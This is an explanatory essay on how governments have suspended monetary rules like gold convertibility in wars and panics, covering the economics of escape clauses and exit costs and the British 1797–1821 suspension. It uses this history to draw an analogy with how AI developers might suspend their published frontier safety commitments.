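# Suspending Monetary Rules in Emergencies, and What It Suggests for AI Safety Commitments

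## What is a monetary rule, and what does suspending one mean?

A monetary rule is a standing commitment that limits how a government or central bank may create money. The best known is the gold standard, under which the issuer of paper money promised to exchange it for gold at a fixed price. Governments have suspended such rules several times, mostly during wars and bank panics. Some came back into force as promised and some never did. This history helps show whether an institution can set a promise aside in an emergency and still have people believe it afterwards.

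Companies that develop advanced AI may face the same question. Most of the leading ones have published commitments about what they will do if their models become dangerous, and an emergency could give a developer reasons to set one aside. Central banks and treasuries have faced this choice many times, and historians know well what their rules said and how they turned out.

### Convertibility and parity

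Convertibility is the promise to exchange paper money for a fixed weight of gold or silver on demand. Parity is the fixed price of gold in a currency. In the United States, the Coinage Act of 1792 defined the dollar as 24.75 grains of gold. An ounce contains 480 grains, so the parity was $19.39 an ounce. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, treat this fixed price as the essence of the system. The authorities maintained it by buying and selling unlimited amounts of gold at that price. When two countries did this, their exchange rate was fixed as well. For most of the gold standard period, a pound contained as much gold as $4.87.

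Gold coin made up only 17 per cent of the money supply of eleven major countries in 1885 and 10 per cent in 1913, according to a survey by the economist Lawrence Officer for the Economic History Association. The rest was mainly banknotes and deposits, with some silver. Convertibility limits how many notes a central bank can issue. The bank creates notes when it makes loans or buys securities, and each new note is one more claim on the same stock of gold. If it issues too many, prices rise at home while the price of gold stays fixed. Gold is then relatively cheap, so people exchange their notes for it and ship it abroad. This drains the bank's reserve, and the bank has to lend less.

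Suppose a bank has issued 300 notes, each promising one gold coin. It holds 100 coins in its vault and has lent the other 200 to merchants. On an ordinary day, coins come in about as fast as they go out. Then people hear a rumour of invasion, and the holders of 60 notes ask for coin. The bank pays, which leaves it with 40 coins against 240 notes, or one coin for every six notes instead of one for every three. To restore the old ratio without finding more gold, it would have to reduce its notes to 120 by calling in 120 of the 200 coins it has lent, in the middle of a panic. If it does nothing and the holders of 40 more notes ask for coin, the vault will be empty with 200 notes still outstanding.

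The bank has a way out if the government lets it stop paying coin for a time. The 40 coins stay in the vault, the merchants keep their loans, and the 240 notes go on circulating because people expect coin for them later. A note's value in the meantime depends on that expectation. If people think there is a nine in ten chance that the bank will one day pay a full coin for a note, and that it will otherwise pay nothing, the note should trade at about nine tenths of a coin, minus a discount for the wait. The price of a note during a suspension is therefore a visible measure of credibility, the degree to which others expect a promise to be kept and act on that expectation.

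Some monetary rules directly limited how many notes a bank could issue. Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank of England issue £14 million in notes without gold behind them, and required gold for every note above that. A government could suspend this limit while the Bank kept exchanging its notes for gold, so it matters in each case which rule was suspended.

### Suspension and four things it is not

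Suspending a rule means setting it aside temporarily without abolishing it. Lawyers have defined the idea more exactly than monetary historians. Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, countries that suspend a treaty need not perform it during the suspension, but their legal relations under it otherwise continue. They must also refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. This last duty matters for monetary rules too, because a government that prints enough paper money during a suspension can make the old parity impossible to restore, even if it has promised to return to it.

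The standard example of suspension is British. In February 1797, after a run on the country banks and with a French invasion threatening, the government released the Bank of England from paying gold for its notes. People at the time expected this to last for months, but it lasted until 1821, when the Bank resumed payment at the old parity. Bordo (1999), in *Monetary Policy Regimes, the Gold Standard, and the Great Depression*, calls the gold standard a contingent rule because the public understood that it could lapse in a war and would return some time afterwards. Suspension does not always show in the law. Between August 1914 and March 1919, Britain was still formally on the gold standard, but in practice the authorities prevented people from converting their notes.

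Amending a rule changes its terms but leaves it in force. In 1834 and 1837 Congress reduced the gold content of the dollar, which raised the price of an ounce from $19.39 to $20.67, about 6.6 per cent. The technical case was that the United States then coined gold and silver at a legal ratio of 15 to 1 while the market ratio had moved to about 15½ to 1, so gold had largely dropped out of circulation. Bordo and Kydland also report a less innocent explanation, that President Jackson's supporters wanted a flood of gold coin to discredit the Second Bank of the United States and make its notes unnecessary. They argue that if people accept that new information prompted the change, they behave much as if the new terms had applied from the start, but if they suspect opportunism, they begin to expect more of it. Amending a treaty requires the agreement of the parties, whereas a legislature can amend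 a coinage law without asking the people who hold the coins, and a company can rewrite its own policy without asking anyone.

A breach is a failure to do what the rule requires when nothing in the rule excuses it. For the gold standard, Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, name two kinds: putting off the return to convertibility after the war and a reasonable delay have passed, and returning at a lower parity. France's case shows that a suspension can begin properly and still end in the second kind of breach. France suspended convertibility when the First World War broke out, which the public probably regarded as permissible, but resumed in the 1920s with less gold in the franc. This resembles the American change of 1834, but it was worse because people had held French notes and bonds through the war on the understanding that the old franc would come back.

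Abandonment ends a rule, or replaces it with a weaker one, with no promise to return. Until 1873, American law provided for silver dollars as well as gold ones. The Coinage Act of that year ended the coinage of silver dollars without promising to restore it. Supporters of silver called the act the "Crime of '73" and campaigned for years to reverse it, but they could not accuse Congress of failing to end a suspension, because it had never declared one.

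Finally, a rule may expire by its own terms. A patent, for example, gives an inventor exclusive use of an invention for a fixed number of years. When the right ends, nobody has broken or suspended the promise, because the end date was known from the start. An escape clause, which sets out in advance when and how a rule may be suspended, instead requires someone to judge that an emergency has arrived, and the rule is supposed to return when the emergency is over.

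A suspension that will last two years is often hard to distinguish at first from one that will never end. Bordo and Kydland acknowledge this and suggest looking at official statements, parliamentary debates, how often the country has suspended the rule before, and whether people's decisions show that they still expect a return to it. The last is probably the most informative, because officials have reason to call an abandonment temporary, while someone who buys a bond at a high price is risking money on a return to the rule.

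### What AI developers have promised

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic still uses METR's name for its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of the frameworks cover AI that can help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research.

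Most of them centre on the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to get them ready. His example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer promises to release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting that advice, and to guard its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If the developer cannot do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it.

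Such a commitment requires little of a developer until the "if" comes true. A bank under the gold standard had to pay coin every day, whereas a developer whose models are nowhere near the threshold mainly has to keep testing them. It can go on training models in the meantime without breaking or suspending its commitment. But the condition is no longer remote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

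When a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, keeping the commitment may require a pause, meaning a halt or delay in training or releasing models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the 2023 document that set out the idea, asks whether a developer is prepared to stop improving its models until its protections have caught up. Suppose tests in March show that a model in training is close to the threshold, and security good enough to protect it will not be ready until September. A developer that keeps its commitment stops training for six months. One that suspends it carries on training with the security it has and promises to apply the rule again later. The word "suspension" can mislead because it sounds like a halt to AI development, which usually continues when the commitment is suspended. In the bank example above, too, keeping the promise meant calling in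 the merchants' loans, while suspending it let business continue.

The frameworks differ in what they would halt. METR finds conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before it releases models with "High" capabilities, and at the "Critical" level it must also halt development until the safeguards meet the required standard. Amazon's framework has conditions only for deployment, so suspending it would mean releasing a model to the public but would not affect whether Amazon could keep developing it.

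It is uncertain how firmly these commitments bind developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits check whether developers comply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked clear decision authority, which may leave open who is entitled to declare a suspension. The commitments have begun to gain some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

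Some companies have already breached their AI safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in the months after it, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The original signatories were to do so by a summit in France in early 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories with no framework at all, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. These breaches are hard to describe as suspensions, because an emergency does not prevent a company from publishing a document.

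### The monetary episodes

The main monetary cases are below, with dates that largely follow Bordo and Schwartz.

| Country and dates | Rule | Who suspended it | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1797–1821 | Convertibility | Government, for the Bank of England | Yes, at the old parity |
| Britain, 1847, 1857 and 1866 | Limit on notes without gold behind them | Government | Yes, each time |
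| France, 1848–50 | Convertibility | Provisional government | Yes |
| United States, 1862–79 | Convertibility | Banks and the Treasury | Yes, at the old parity |
| France, 1870–78 | Convertibility | Government and legislature | Yes |
| Argentina, 1885–99 | Convertibility | Government | Yes, at a lower parity |
| Chile, 1898–1925 | Convertibility | Legislature | Yes, at a lower parity |
| Britain, 1914–25 | Convertibility | Bank of England and government | Yes, at the old parity |
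| France, 1914–28 | Convertibility | Government | Yes, at a lower parity |
| Britain, 1931 | Convertibility | Government | No |
| United States, 1933–34 | Convertibility | President and Congress | In part, at a lower parity |
| United States, 1971 | Convertibility | President | No |

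## Why might a rule with an emergency exit be trusted more than one without?

People judge a promise by what they expect the promiser to do, so a promise without exceptions can be less believable than it looks. Few people expect a government to go on paying out gold through an invasion. If a rule allows for that case in advance, they may believe the rest of it more readily.

### Time inconsistency

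A promise is time-inconsistent when it is worth making today but will not be worth keeping later. People can foresee this, so they doubt the promise from the start. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees, they would stay away. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost. People know this, so they build anyway, and the government ends up paying for flood defences it wanted to avoid. A law against building would prevent this, but just announcing a tough policy would not.

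Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. Trouble arises even when the government is neither selfish nor short-sighted, because people make decisions now based on the policy they expect later. A planner who fixes the later policy at the outset counts its effect on those early decisions, while one who chooses again when the time comes rightly leaves that effect out, because those decisions have already been made. The two planners therefore choose differently. Economists call the second approach discretion.

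Kydland and Prescott apply this to inflation. In a simple numerical version, output is y = π − πᵉ, where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. Output rises when inflation is higher than expected, because wages are already fixed and labour becomes cheaper to hire. The authority dislikes inflation and wants output to be 1 instead of its normal level of 0, perhaps because taxes keep employment too low, so its loss is ½π² + ½(y − 1)².

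If people expect zero inflation and get it, the loss is 0.5. But once they have signed their wage agreements, the authority can raise output to 0.5 and cut the loss to 0.25 by setting inflation at 0.5. People see this coming and expect more than zero. The authority has no reason to surprise them only when they expect inflation of 1. By then output is back at 0 and the loss is 1, so the freedom to choose inflation has doubled the loss without raising output.

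A binding rule of zero inflation would solve this. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) ask whether reputation could replace a formal rule. In their model, an authority that creates surprise inflation gains at once but loses later, because people then expect high inflation. This threat only partly restrains the authority, so inflation ends up between the ideal rate and the discretionary one, and closer to the discretionary one the less the authority cares about the future. This is a reason to doubt that reputation would restrain a government in an emergency, since a government that fears losing a war may not care much about its credibility in ten years.

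Economists still take the problem seriously. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues build it into a standard modern model of the economy and find a large loss compared with inflation targeting.

The same problem affects government debt, and Bordo and Kydland see this as the main reason for the gold standard. A government that has already sold its bonds can avoid unpopular taxes by defaulting on them, either openly or by letting inflation reduce their value. In an extreme case they cite from a model of Prescott's, a government that cannot commit itself always defaults. Lenders know this, so its bonds are worthless and it has to balance its budget every year, even during wars, when it most needs to borrow. A promise to pay in gold helps because it makes default by inflation harder to carry out and easier to see.

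### The gold standard as a contingent rule

A government that had to keep its promise to exchange money for gold during a war could not print money to pay its soldiers, but nobody would lend to a government that could drop the promise whenever it liked. Bordo and Kydland argue that the main gold-standard countries avoided both problems by treating gold as a contingent rule, meaning one they could suspend in an emergency such as a war.

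As Bordo and Kydland state the rule, the country is off gold from the day a war starts until it ends, plus a delay for adjustment that is the same after every war, and on gold at all other times. In peacetime, people who expect a war will pay less for bonds than they would if the promise had no exceptions. Bordo and Kydland presume that the extra freedom to finance the war outweighs this loss.

Bordo and Schwartz set three conditions for suspending the rule. The emergency must be well understood, so that the public can tell when it has arrived. It must also come from outside, because an authority that could cause the emergency could escape its promise at will. Once the emergency has safely passed, the authority must restore convertibility at the old parity.

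Each condition protects people who lent money because they trusted the promise. Suppose that during a war the paper pound falls to 80 per cent of its old value in gold, and someone buys a £100 bond with paper now worth £80 in gold. If the old parity returns before the bond matures, the buyer is repaid £100 worth of gold, a gain of 25 per cent before interest. If the government instead fixes a new parity at the wartime price, the gain disappears. Lenders who trust that the old parity will return will therefore accept a lower interest rate during the war.

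The promise to return to the old parity is time-inconsistent. Once the war is over and the bonds are sold, the government has the money, and keeping the promise would mean higher taxes and falling prices. Bordo and Kydland note that delay is most tempting when lenders trusted the promise and paid a high price for the bonds. Britain and the United States did eventually return at the old parity.

War is less clearly an outside event than the theory assumes. France declared war on Prussia in July 1870 and suspended convertibility in August. The rule probably requires only that no government would start a war in order to stop paying gold. Bordo and Schwartz think that a temporary suspension in a bank panic may also have been part of the rule, provided that the authorities had not caused the panic. But the public finds it harder to tell who caused a panic than to tell that there is a war, so suspending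 in a panic is more likely to arouse suspicion. Bordo and Schwartz list a sudden fall in a country's export prices relative to its import prices as a third possible case, with the same difficulty.

In principle, the best plan would have an exception for every circumstance in which society would be better off without the rule. Bordo and Kydland advise against including them all, because a long list makes the rule hard to follow and leaves people unsure whether the government means to keep it. A practical rule may therefore include only the most important emergency. The government will then sometimes have to keep the rule when the best plan would have allowed an exception.

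Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck made a related argument about government debt in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988). They observed that governments mostly defaulted in visibly bad times, usually paid part of what they owed, and could usually borrow again soon afterwards. They argued that this was because lenders never expected full payment in every circumstance. If lenders expect full payment nine times in ten and half payment the tenth time, they get back 95 per cent on average, and they can make up the difference in advance by charging about 5.3 per cent more.

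Grossman and Van Huyck call a default excusable if lenders understood beforehand that the circumstances would excuse it, even if this was never written down. An excusable default does not damage the borrower's reputation, but repudiation, a failure to pay without such an excuse, does. Bordo and Kydland, who borrow the term "bad outcome" from them, argue that a government breaks the rule if it cites a bad outcome that was not in the original plan, however bad that outcome is.

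### Putting a price on leaving

Somebody still has to decide whether there is an emergency, and if the authority decides, it may declare one too often. Several economists have dealt with this by attaching a penalty, usually written c, to leaving the rule. The authority may leave whenever it chooses, but it incurs c each time, so it leaves only when the benefit is larger than c.

Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, propose combining a simple rule that outsiders can verify with discretion for unusual circumstances. The standard objections to simple rules were mostly that they do badly when something extraordinary happens. Flood and Isard argue that these objections lose their force once the authority can override the rule in such cases.

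In Susanne Lohmann's model of a central bank, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low on average, but such a banker does too little when the economy is hit hard. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but the bank is designed so that using this power harms the government. In ordinary years the harm would outweigh the benefit, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes. In an extreme year dismissal would be worthwhile, and the banker, who knows this, gives way before the government has to act.

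In practice, many things can deter a government from using the exit. A finance minister who devalues may lose office. Bordo and Kydland report that before 1914 the Swedish parliament could change the gold laws only by passing the same decision twice, with an election in between. Some rules have charged money for using the exit.

Obstfeld (1991) points out in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that the penalty for using the exit has to fall on the policymaker alone, as with a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. A cost to society as a whole will not lead to the best possible rule, because a policymaker who weighs that cost still makes a fresh choice each time.

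### A worked example

Adding emergencies to the inflation example shows the effect of the exit cost. Output is now y = π − πᵉ + ε, where the shock ε is 0 in 90% of years, +3 (a boom) in 5%, and −3 (a slump) in 5%. People form their expectation πᵉ before the shock, and the authority sets inflation π after seeing it. The loss is still ½π² + ½(y − 1)², and the rule is zero inflation.

Zero inflation gives output of ε − πᵉ, so the gap between the output the authority wants and the output it gets by keeping inflation at zero is g = 1 + πᵉ − ε. Keeping the rule leads to a loss of ½g². If the authority leaves the rule, it does best to set inflation at g/2, which closes half the gap and reduces the loss to g²/4. The authority therefore leaves if lowering the loss by g²/4 is worth more than c.

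If the authority cannot leave the rule, people expect zero inflation, so the gap is 1 in an ordinary year, −2 in a boom and 4 in a slump. The losses are 0.5, 2 and 8, and the average loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.95.

With full discretion, people expect inflation of 1, as they did before. The gaps are 2, −1 and 5, the losses are 1, 0.25 and 6.25, and the average loss is 1.225. Discretion handles the slump better than the fixed rule does, but it produces inflation in every ordinary year. An exit cost close to zero has the same result. A company that can set aside its own policy without consequence is in roughly this position.

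For comparison, an ideal plan would offset half of each shock and otherwise keep inflation at zero. If people were certain the authority would stick to it, the average loss would be 0.725. An escape clause is meant to get close to this with a much simpler promise.

Suppose the authority can leave the rule for a penalty of 0.5, and people expect it to leave only in booms and slumps. Expected inflation is then about 0.05, because high inflation in slumps slightly outweighs falling prices in booms. In an ordinary year the gap is 1.05, and leaving would reduce the authority's loss by only 0.28, less than the penalty, so it stays. Leaving reduces the loss by 0.95 in a boom and 4.11 in a slump, so it leaves in both, as people expected. The average loss, including the penalty in one year out of ten, is 0.80, which is lower than under the fixed rule.

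Suppose instead that people expect the authority to leave the rule in ordinary years too. Expected inflation is then about 1.05, and people agree higher wages. If the authority keeps inflation at zero in an ordinary year, output will fall well below normal. The gap is 2.05, and the authority leaves because doing so reduces the loss by 1.05, which is more than the exit cost. It also leaves in a slump, but not in a boom, when the shock itself closes most of the gap. This expectation is therefore also correct. The average loss is 1.76, far worse than under full discretion, partly because the authority now incurs the exit cost in nineteen years out of twenty.

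The economy and the authority are the same in both outcomes. Only people's expectations differ, and in each case the authority's response proved them right.

With an exit cost of 1.1, the second outcome is impossible. Even if people expected the authority to leave in ordinary years, leaving would reduce its loss by only 1.05, so it would stay. People who reason this through will not expect it to leave in those years. In the one remaining outcome, the authority leaves only in slumps. Expected inflation is then 0.10, leaving in a slump reduces the loss by 4.21, and the average loss is 0.90.

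| Arrangement | Expected inflation | When the authority leaves zero inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule it cannot leave | 0 | Never | 0.95 |
| Full discretion | 1 | Always | 1.225 |
| Exit cost 0.5, exit expected only in crises | 0.05 | Booms and slumps | 0.80 |
| Exit cost 0.5, exit also expected in ordinary years | 1.05 | Ordinary years and slumps | 1.76 |
| Exit cost 1.1 | 0.10 | Slumps | 0.90 |

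A higher penalty for leaving the rule makes the exit safer in ordinary years, when the authority isn't supposed to use it. Leaving in an ordinary year is worth 0.28 to the authority if nobody expects it and 1.05 if everyone does, because people have then built the expected inflation into their wages, which makes keeping the rule painful. A penalty of 0.5 lies between these two figures, so it deters the authority only while people trust it to keep the rule. A penalty of 1.1 is higher than both, so the authority keeps the rule in ordinary years whatever people expect. In a slump, leaving is worth about 4, so the authority can still use the exit even with the higher penalty.

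The exit that is easier to use does better if all goes well (0.80 against 0.90, where lower is better). But if there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that people will come to expect the worse outcome, the exit that is harder to use does better on average.

The example also shows why people might trust a rule with an exit more. The figure of 0.95 for the fixed rule holds only if the authority cannot abandon the rule, which is seldom true of a government. In a slump, the authority would save 4 by breaking a rule that everyone expected it to keep. So people will believe a promise never to leave only if the authority would lose at least 4 by breaking it. For them to believe that it will keep the rule in ordinary years, a loss of about 1.05 is enough. An authority whose loss would fall between these two amounts can credibly promise to keep the rule in ordinary years, but not in every year.

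These averages count the exit cost as a loss to society. If that cost is a penalty on the policymaker alone, as Obstfeld recommends, the three outcomes with an exit have averages of 0.75, 1.28 and 0.85. Their order is the same, and the bad outcome is still worse than full discretion.

### When people expect the exit

The two outcomes at a cost of 0.5 are a small version of Obstfeld's main result. He studied countries that fix their exchange rate but may devalue, as in the European Monetary System, where governments pegged their currencies to one another and sometimes changed the pegs. In his model, shocks can be of any size within a range, and the government devalues when one is large enough. He works out the best point at which to devalue, then sets the political cost of devaluing so that a government would choose that point. This works if people expect it to, but often a different expectation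 would also prove correct.

One of his numerical cases has three self-confirming outcomes. He measures how bad each one is by how much more volatile the economy would have to become to leave a perfectly trusted authority equally badly off. In the best outcome, the chance of devaluation is 13 per cent in each period and the required increase in volatility is 87 per cent. The figure for a permanently fixed rate is 100 per cent, so the escape clause is a modest improvement in this outcome. The other two outcomes are worse than a fixed rate, at 240 and 329 per cent, and the last is almost as bad as having no rule.

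How often this would happen depends on the government. Obstfeld finds only one outcome when the government is fairly unwilling to accommodate higher wages with inflation and has little reason to want surprises. A government need not be reckless to face three outcomes. By Obstfeld's estimate, the government in that case is about as accommodating as a policymaker who would accept three years of unemployment two percentage points above normal to bring inflation permanently from 1 per cent to zero.

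An exit that people do not trust can do harm even if the government never uses it. If people expect a devaluation that does not come, they agree wages that are too high for the exchange rate, and unemployment rises. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well. In 1989 its unit labour costs rose by 6.3 per cent, against 2.6 per cent in the European Community as a whole, and unemployment was 12 per cent. Its three-month interest rate was 12.7 per cent, against 7.1 per cent in Germany. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt gave lenders another reason to be wary, so these figures fit his account but do not prove it.

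One remedy in the example was to raise the exit cost, but this requires knowing how high to set it. Below about 1.05 the bad outcome is possible, and above about 2.05 a cost that falls on society makes having the exit worse than having no exit. Both limits depend on the size of the shocks and the authority's dislike of inflation, which nobody knows precisely. Obstfeld makes the same objection to more elaborate penalties, such as one that grows with the size of the devaluation, because they would help only if their designers knew the structure of the economy in great detail.

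The kind of emergency also matters. The Bretton Woods system, which linked currencies to the dollar after the Second World War, let countries change their fixed exchange rates in a "fundamental disequilibrium". Bordo (1993), in *The Gold Standard, Bretton Woods and Other Monetary Regimes*, argues that this invited speculative attacks, which weakened the escape clause. People who expect a devaluation sell the currency, which drains the reserves the government needs to avoid one, so they can help create the condition that permits it. An exit for wartime was much less exposed to this because selling pounds could not start a war. The requirement that an emergency come from outside therefore has to exclude emergencies caused by the public's expectations as well as those caused by the authority's own conduct.

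In Obstfeld's model, as in the worked example, the authority never reverses the inflation that follows an exit. But a government that suspended gold convertibility and promised to return at the old parity was promising to bring prices back down. If people believed it, they would have expected a suspension to raise prices for only a few years. This probably made a self-fulfilling suspension less likely under gold than under Bretton Woods, but only in countries where people believed the promise to return.

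### Holding on too long

An authority that keeps its rule through a bad slump may end up less trusted, even though refusing to use the exit shows that it is tough. *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Masson and Drazen, 1994) shows this for a government that keeps its exchange rate fixed in good times and devalues if unemployment gets too high. Even a tough government has a limit. If unemployment tends to persist, refusing to devalue this year leaves the government with higher unemployment next year, closer to the point where it would have to devalue.

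The worked example shows this if the exit cost is 1.1 and half of any shortfall in output below its normal level carries over into the following year. If the authority leaves the rule in a slump, output is about −1.05. The next year starts with a shock of about −0.5, and leaving again would save it 0.66. If it keeps to the rule, output falls to −3.1. The next year starts with a shock of about −1.55, and leaving would save it 1.76. (Both savings assume that expected inflation stays at 0.10.) Keeping to the rule improves the authority's credibility by showing people that it puts a high cost on leaving, but it also makes the gain from leaving the next year nearly three times as large. Which effect is stronger depends on how long slumps last and how uncertain people were about the authority beforehand.

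Masson and Drazen looked for this effect in the gap between French and German interest rates, which should widen when investors think France is more likely to devalue against the German mark. They found evidence of the effect. The test covers one pair of countries in one exchange-rate system, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

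## How did Britain and the United States return to gold after long suspensions?

Britain stopped paying gold for Bank of England notes in 1797 and started again in 1821. The United States suspended gold payments at the end of 1861 and resumed them at the start of 1879. Both countries suspended because of war and eventually restored the old parity, so Bordo and Schwartz count both as having kept the contingent rule. But the return required prices to fall, and people in both countries argued over whether and when to do it.

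### The run on gold in 1797

The Bank of England was a private company owned largely by London merchants, but also a major lender to the government. Its gold holdings fell from about £7 million in early 1794 to £3.3 million in late 1795, according to *‘Midas, transmuting all, into paper’* (Chadha and Newby, 2013). Much of the lost gold had gone to support Britain's allies in the war against France. France was also drawing in gold because its paper money, the assignats, had collapsed and it was returning to coin, according to *Danger to the Old Lady of Threadneedle Street* (O’Brien and Palma, 2020).

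People in Britain began to hoard gold because they feared an invasion. In February 1797 farmers near Newcastle sold their cattle cheaply and went, almost all together, to the local banks to exchange their notes for coin. Two days later the Newcastle banks stopped paying out coin. On 22 February a small French force landed at Fishguard in Wales, and the news reached London on the 25th. The next day George III attended an emergency meeting of the Privy Council, his formal body of advisers. The Council ordered the Bank of England to stop paying cash until Parliament could consider the matter. By March the Bank had less than £1 million in gold.

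A Commons committee examined the Bank's books and found assets of £17.6 million against liabilities of £13.8 million, not counting a further £11.7 million of permanent debt owed to it by the government. The Bank was solvent but short of gold because it had lent so much of its money, nearly £10 million of it to the government, and could not get it back quickly.

An order of the Council could not by itself release the Bank from its promise to noteholders, so Parliament ratified it afterwards. The Restriction Act of 3 May 1797 indemnified the Bank against the legal consequences of having already stopped payment. It also made most payments in gold unlawful and let people pay their taxes in notes. The Bank, Prime Minister William Pitt and Parliament had all agreed to the suspension, so it was hard for any of them to disown it later.

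London's merchants also helped. On the Monday after the Council met, they declared that they would accept Bank notes and do their utmost to pay in them, and hundreds of firms signed. O'Brien and Palma note that the Bank had a part in arranging the meeting but could not have forced anyone to sign. The merchants had their own reasons to support the Bank, since they paid one another in its notes and the quantity in circulation had fallen by nearly a fifth in about a month. Interest on short-term government bills had reached 16 or 17 per cent as people sold them to get notes. Once the Bank no longer had to pay gold, it could issue more notes.

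### A promise with a moving date

The first Restriction Act was due to expire after seven weeks. Parliament kept renewing it, as the list compiled by Chadha and Newby shows.

| Date of the Act | When the suspension was to end |
|---|---|
| 3 May 1797 | 24 June 1797 |
| 22 June 1797 | One month after the start of the next session of Parliament |
| 30 November 1797 | One month after a peace treaty |
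| 30 April 1802 | 1 March 1803 |
| 28 February 1803 | Six weeks after the start of the next session |
| 15 December 1803 | Six months after a peace treaty |
| 18 July 1814 | 25 March 1815 |
| 23 March 1815 | 5 July 1816 |
| 21 May 1816 | 5 July 1818 |
| 28 May 1818 | 5 July 1819 |
| 2 July 1819 | In stages, ending on 1 May 1823 |

The law twice required the Bank to resume gold payments after peace, and both times Parliament postponed the return when peace came. Britain and France signed the Treaty of Amiens in March 1802, so the Bank should have resumed payment a month later. Parliament gave it until the following March instead, then extended the suspension again, and the war had restarted by May 1803. Peace returned in 1814, and Parliament again postponed the deadline. Napoleon's escape from Elba in 1815 excuses some of this delay, but the extensions of 1816 and 1818 came after his final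 defeat.

O'Brien and Palma report that the Bank of England wanted to resume gold payments as early as October 1797 and that Pitt refused. The Bank proposed resumption again in August 1798, when its gold had recovered to over 30 per cent of its notes and deposits, and in February 1799. By 1808–09, however, both the Bank and the City of London wanted the suspension to continue. After 1815 the Bank repeatedly asked for more time because the exchange rate was unfavourable. Bordo and Kydland regard these postponements as departures from the rule, each of which gave the public a reason to doubt that gold would return.

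The government was partly responsible for these extensions. *How Fiscal Policy Affects the Price Level* (Antipa 2014) shows that the Bank's holdings of public securities rose by 40 per cent between February 1816 and August 1818. The Bank's directors insisted that they could not resume gold payments until the government repaid a large part of what it owed. The Bank could therefore blame the Treasury for borrowing, and the Treasury could say that the Bank was not ready. None of the Acts extending the suspension provided for a return at any price other than the old one.

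### The Bullion Report

The paper pound kept most of its value for about ten years. But by early 1810, the market price of gold was £4 12s an ounce, about 18 per cent above the official price of £3 17s 10½d, and the pound had fallen by 16 to 20 per cent on the main foreign exchanges.

A Commons committee questioned 29 witnesses and published its Bullion Report in June. It concluded that the Bank had issued too many notes. When notes were convertible, people could exchange them for gold as soon as they began to lose value, and this forced the Bank to lend less. Without that check, the directors asked only whether each borrower was sound. This did not limit total lending, because when prices rise, a sound merchant needs to borrow more to buy the same goods. The committee recommended that the Bank return to gold at the old parity within two years, even if the war continued.

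The Commons debated the report in May 1811 and rejected the two-year deadline by 180 votes to 45. It adopted resolutions by Nicholas Vansittart, a former Treasury minister, which declared that the public held Bank notes to be equivalent to coin. This was plainly untrue, since gold was so far above its official price. But the resolutions also kept the existing legal date for resumption, six months after a peace treaty. The vote was consistent with a contingent rule, since the committee had asked the Bank to resume before the emergency was over.

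Later that year a landowner, Lord King, told his tenants that he would no longer accept notes at face value for rent. Parliament responded with an Act that in practice made the notes legal tender, money that a creditor has to accept. Parliament had avoided this step until then, partly because legal tender status would have made the notes look permanent and invited comparison with the assignats.

O'Brien and Palma argue that the committee was wrong to blame the Bank. Prices had been rising since the 1760s, and the war brought bad harvests, higher taxes, payments to allies and Napoleon's blockade of British trade. The quantity of notes also rose most sharply in 1797, years before the worst inflation. O'Brien and Palma put average inflation at only 1.1 per cent a year between 1797 and 1815, but the end date favours their argument because prices had already fallen a long way by then. On the same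 index, prices were about 56 per cent higher at their peak in 1814 than at the start of 1797. The war probably caused much of the rise, but it is hard to see how prices could have risen so far if people had still been able to exchange their notes for gold.

### Why people kept accepting the notes

O'Brien and Palma think the suspension worked because of the Bank's reputation. During wars before the 1790s, the Bank had not increased its notes faster than the supply of coin, and at times it had reduced them. It had suspended payment in 1696 and 1745 and soon resumed both times. It also refused some of Pitt's loan requests. The run and the invasion scare explain why the suspension came in 1797, but not why people trusted notes they could no longer exchange for gold.

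Their evidence shows that the Bank had been careful, but it is weaker evidence that people accepted the notes for that reason. For nearly all of that century the Bank had to pay gold on demand, so some of its caution was forced. In 1797 people had to guess how the directors would behave without that pressure, and the Bank's record was a limited guide.

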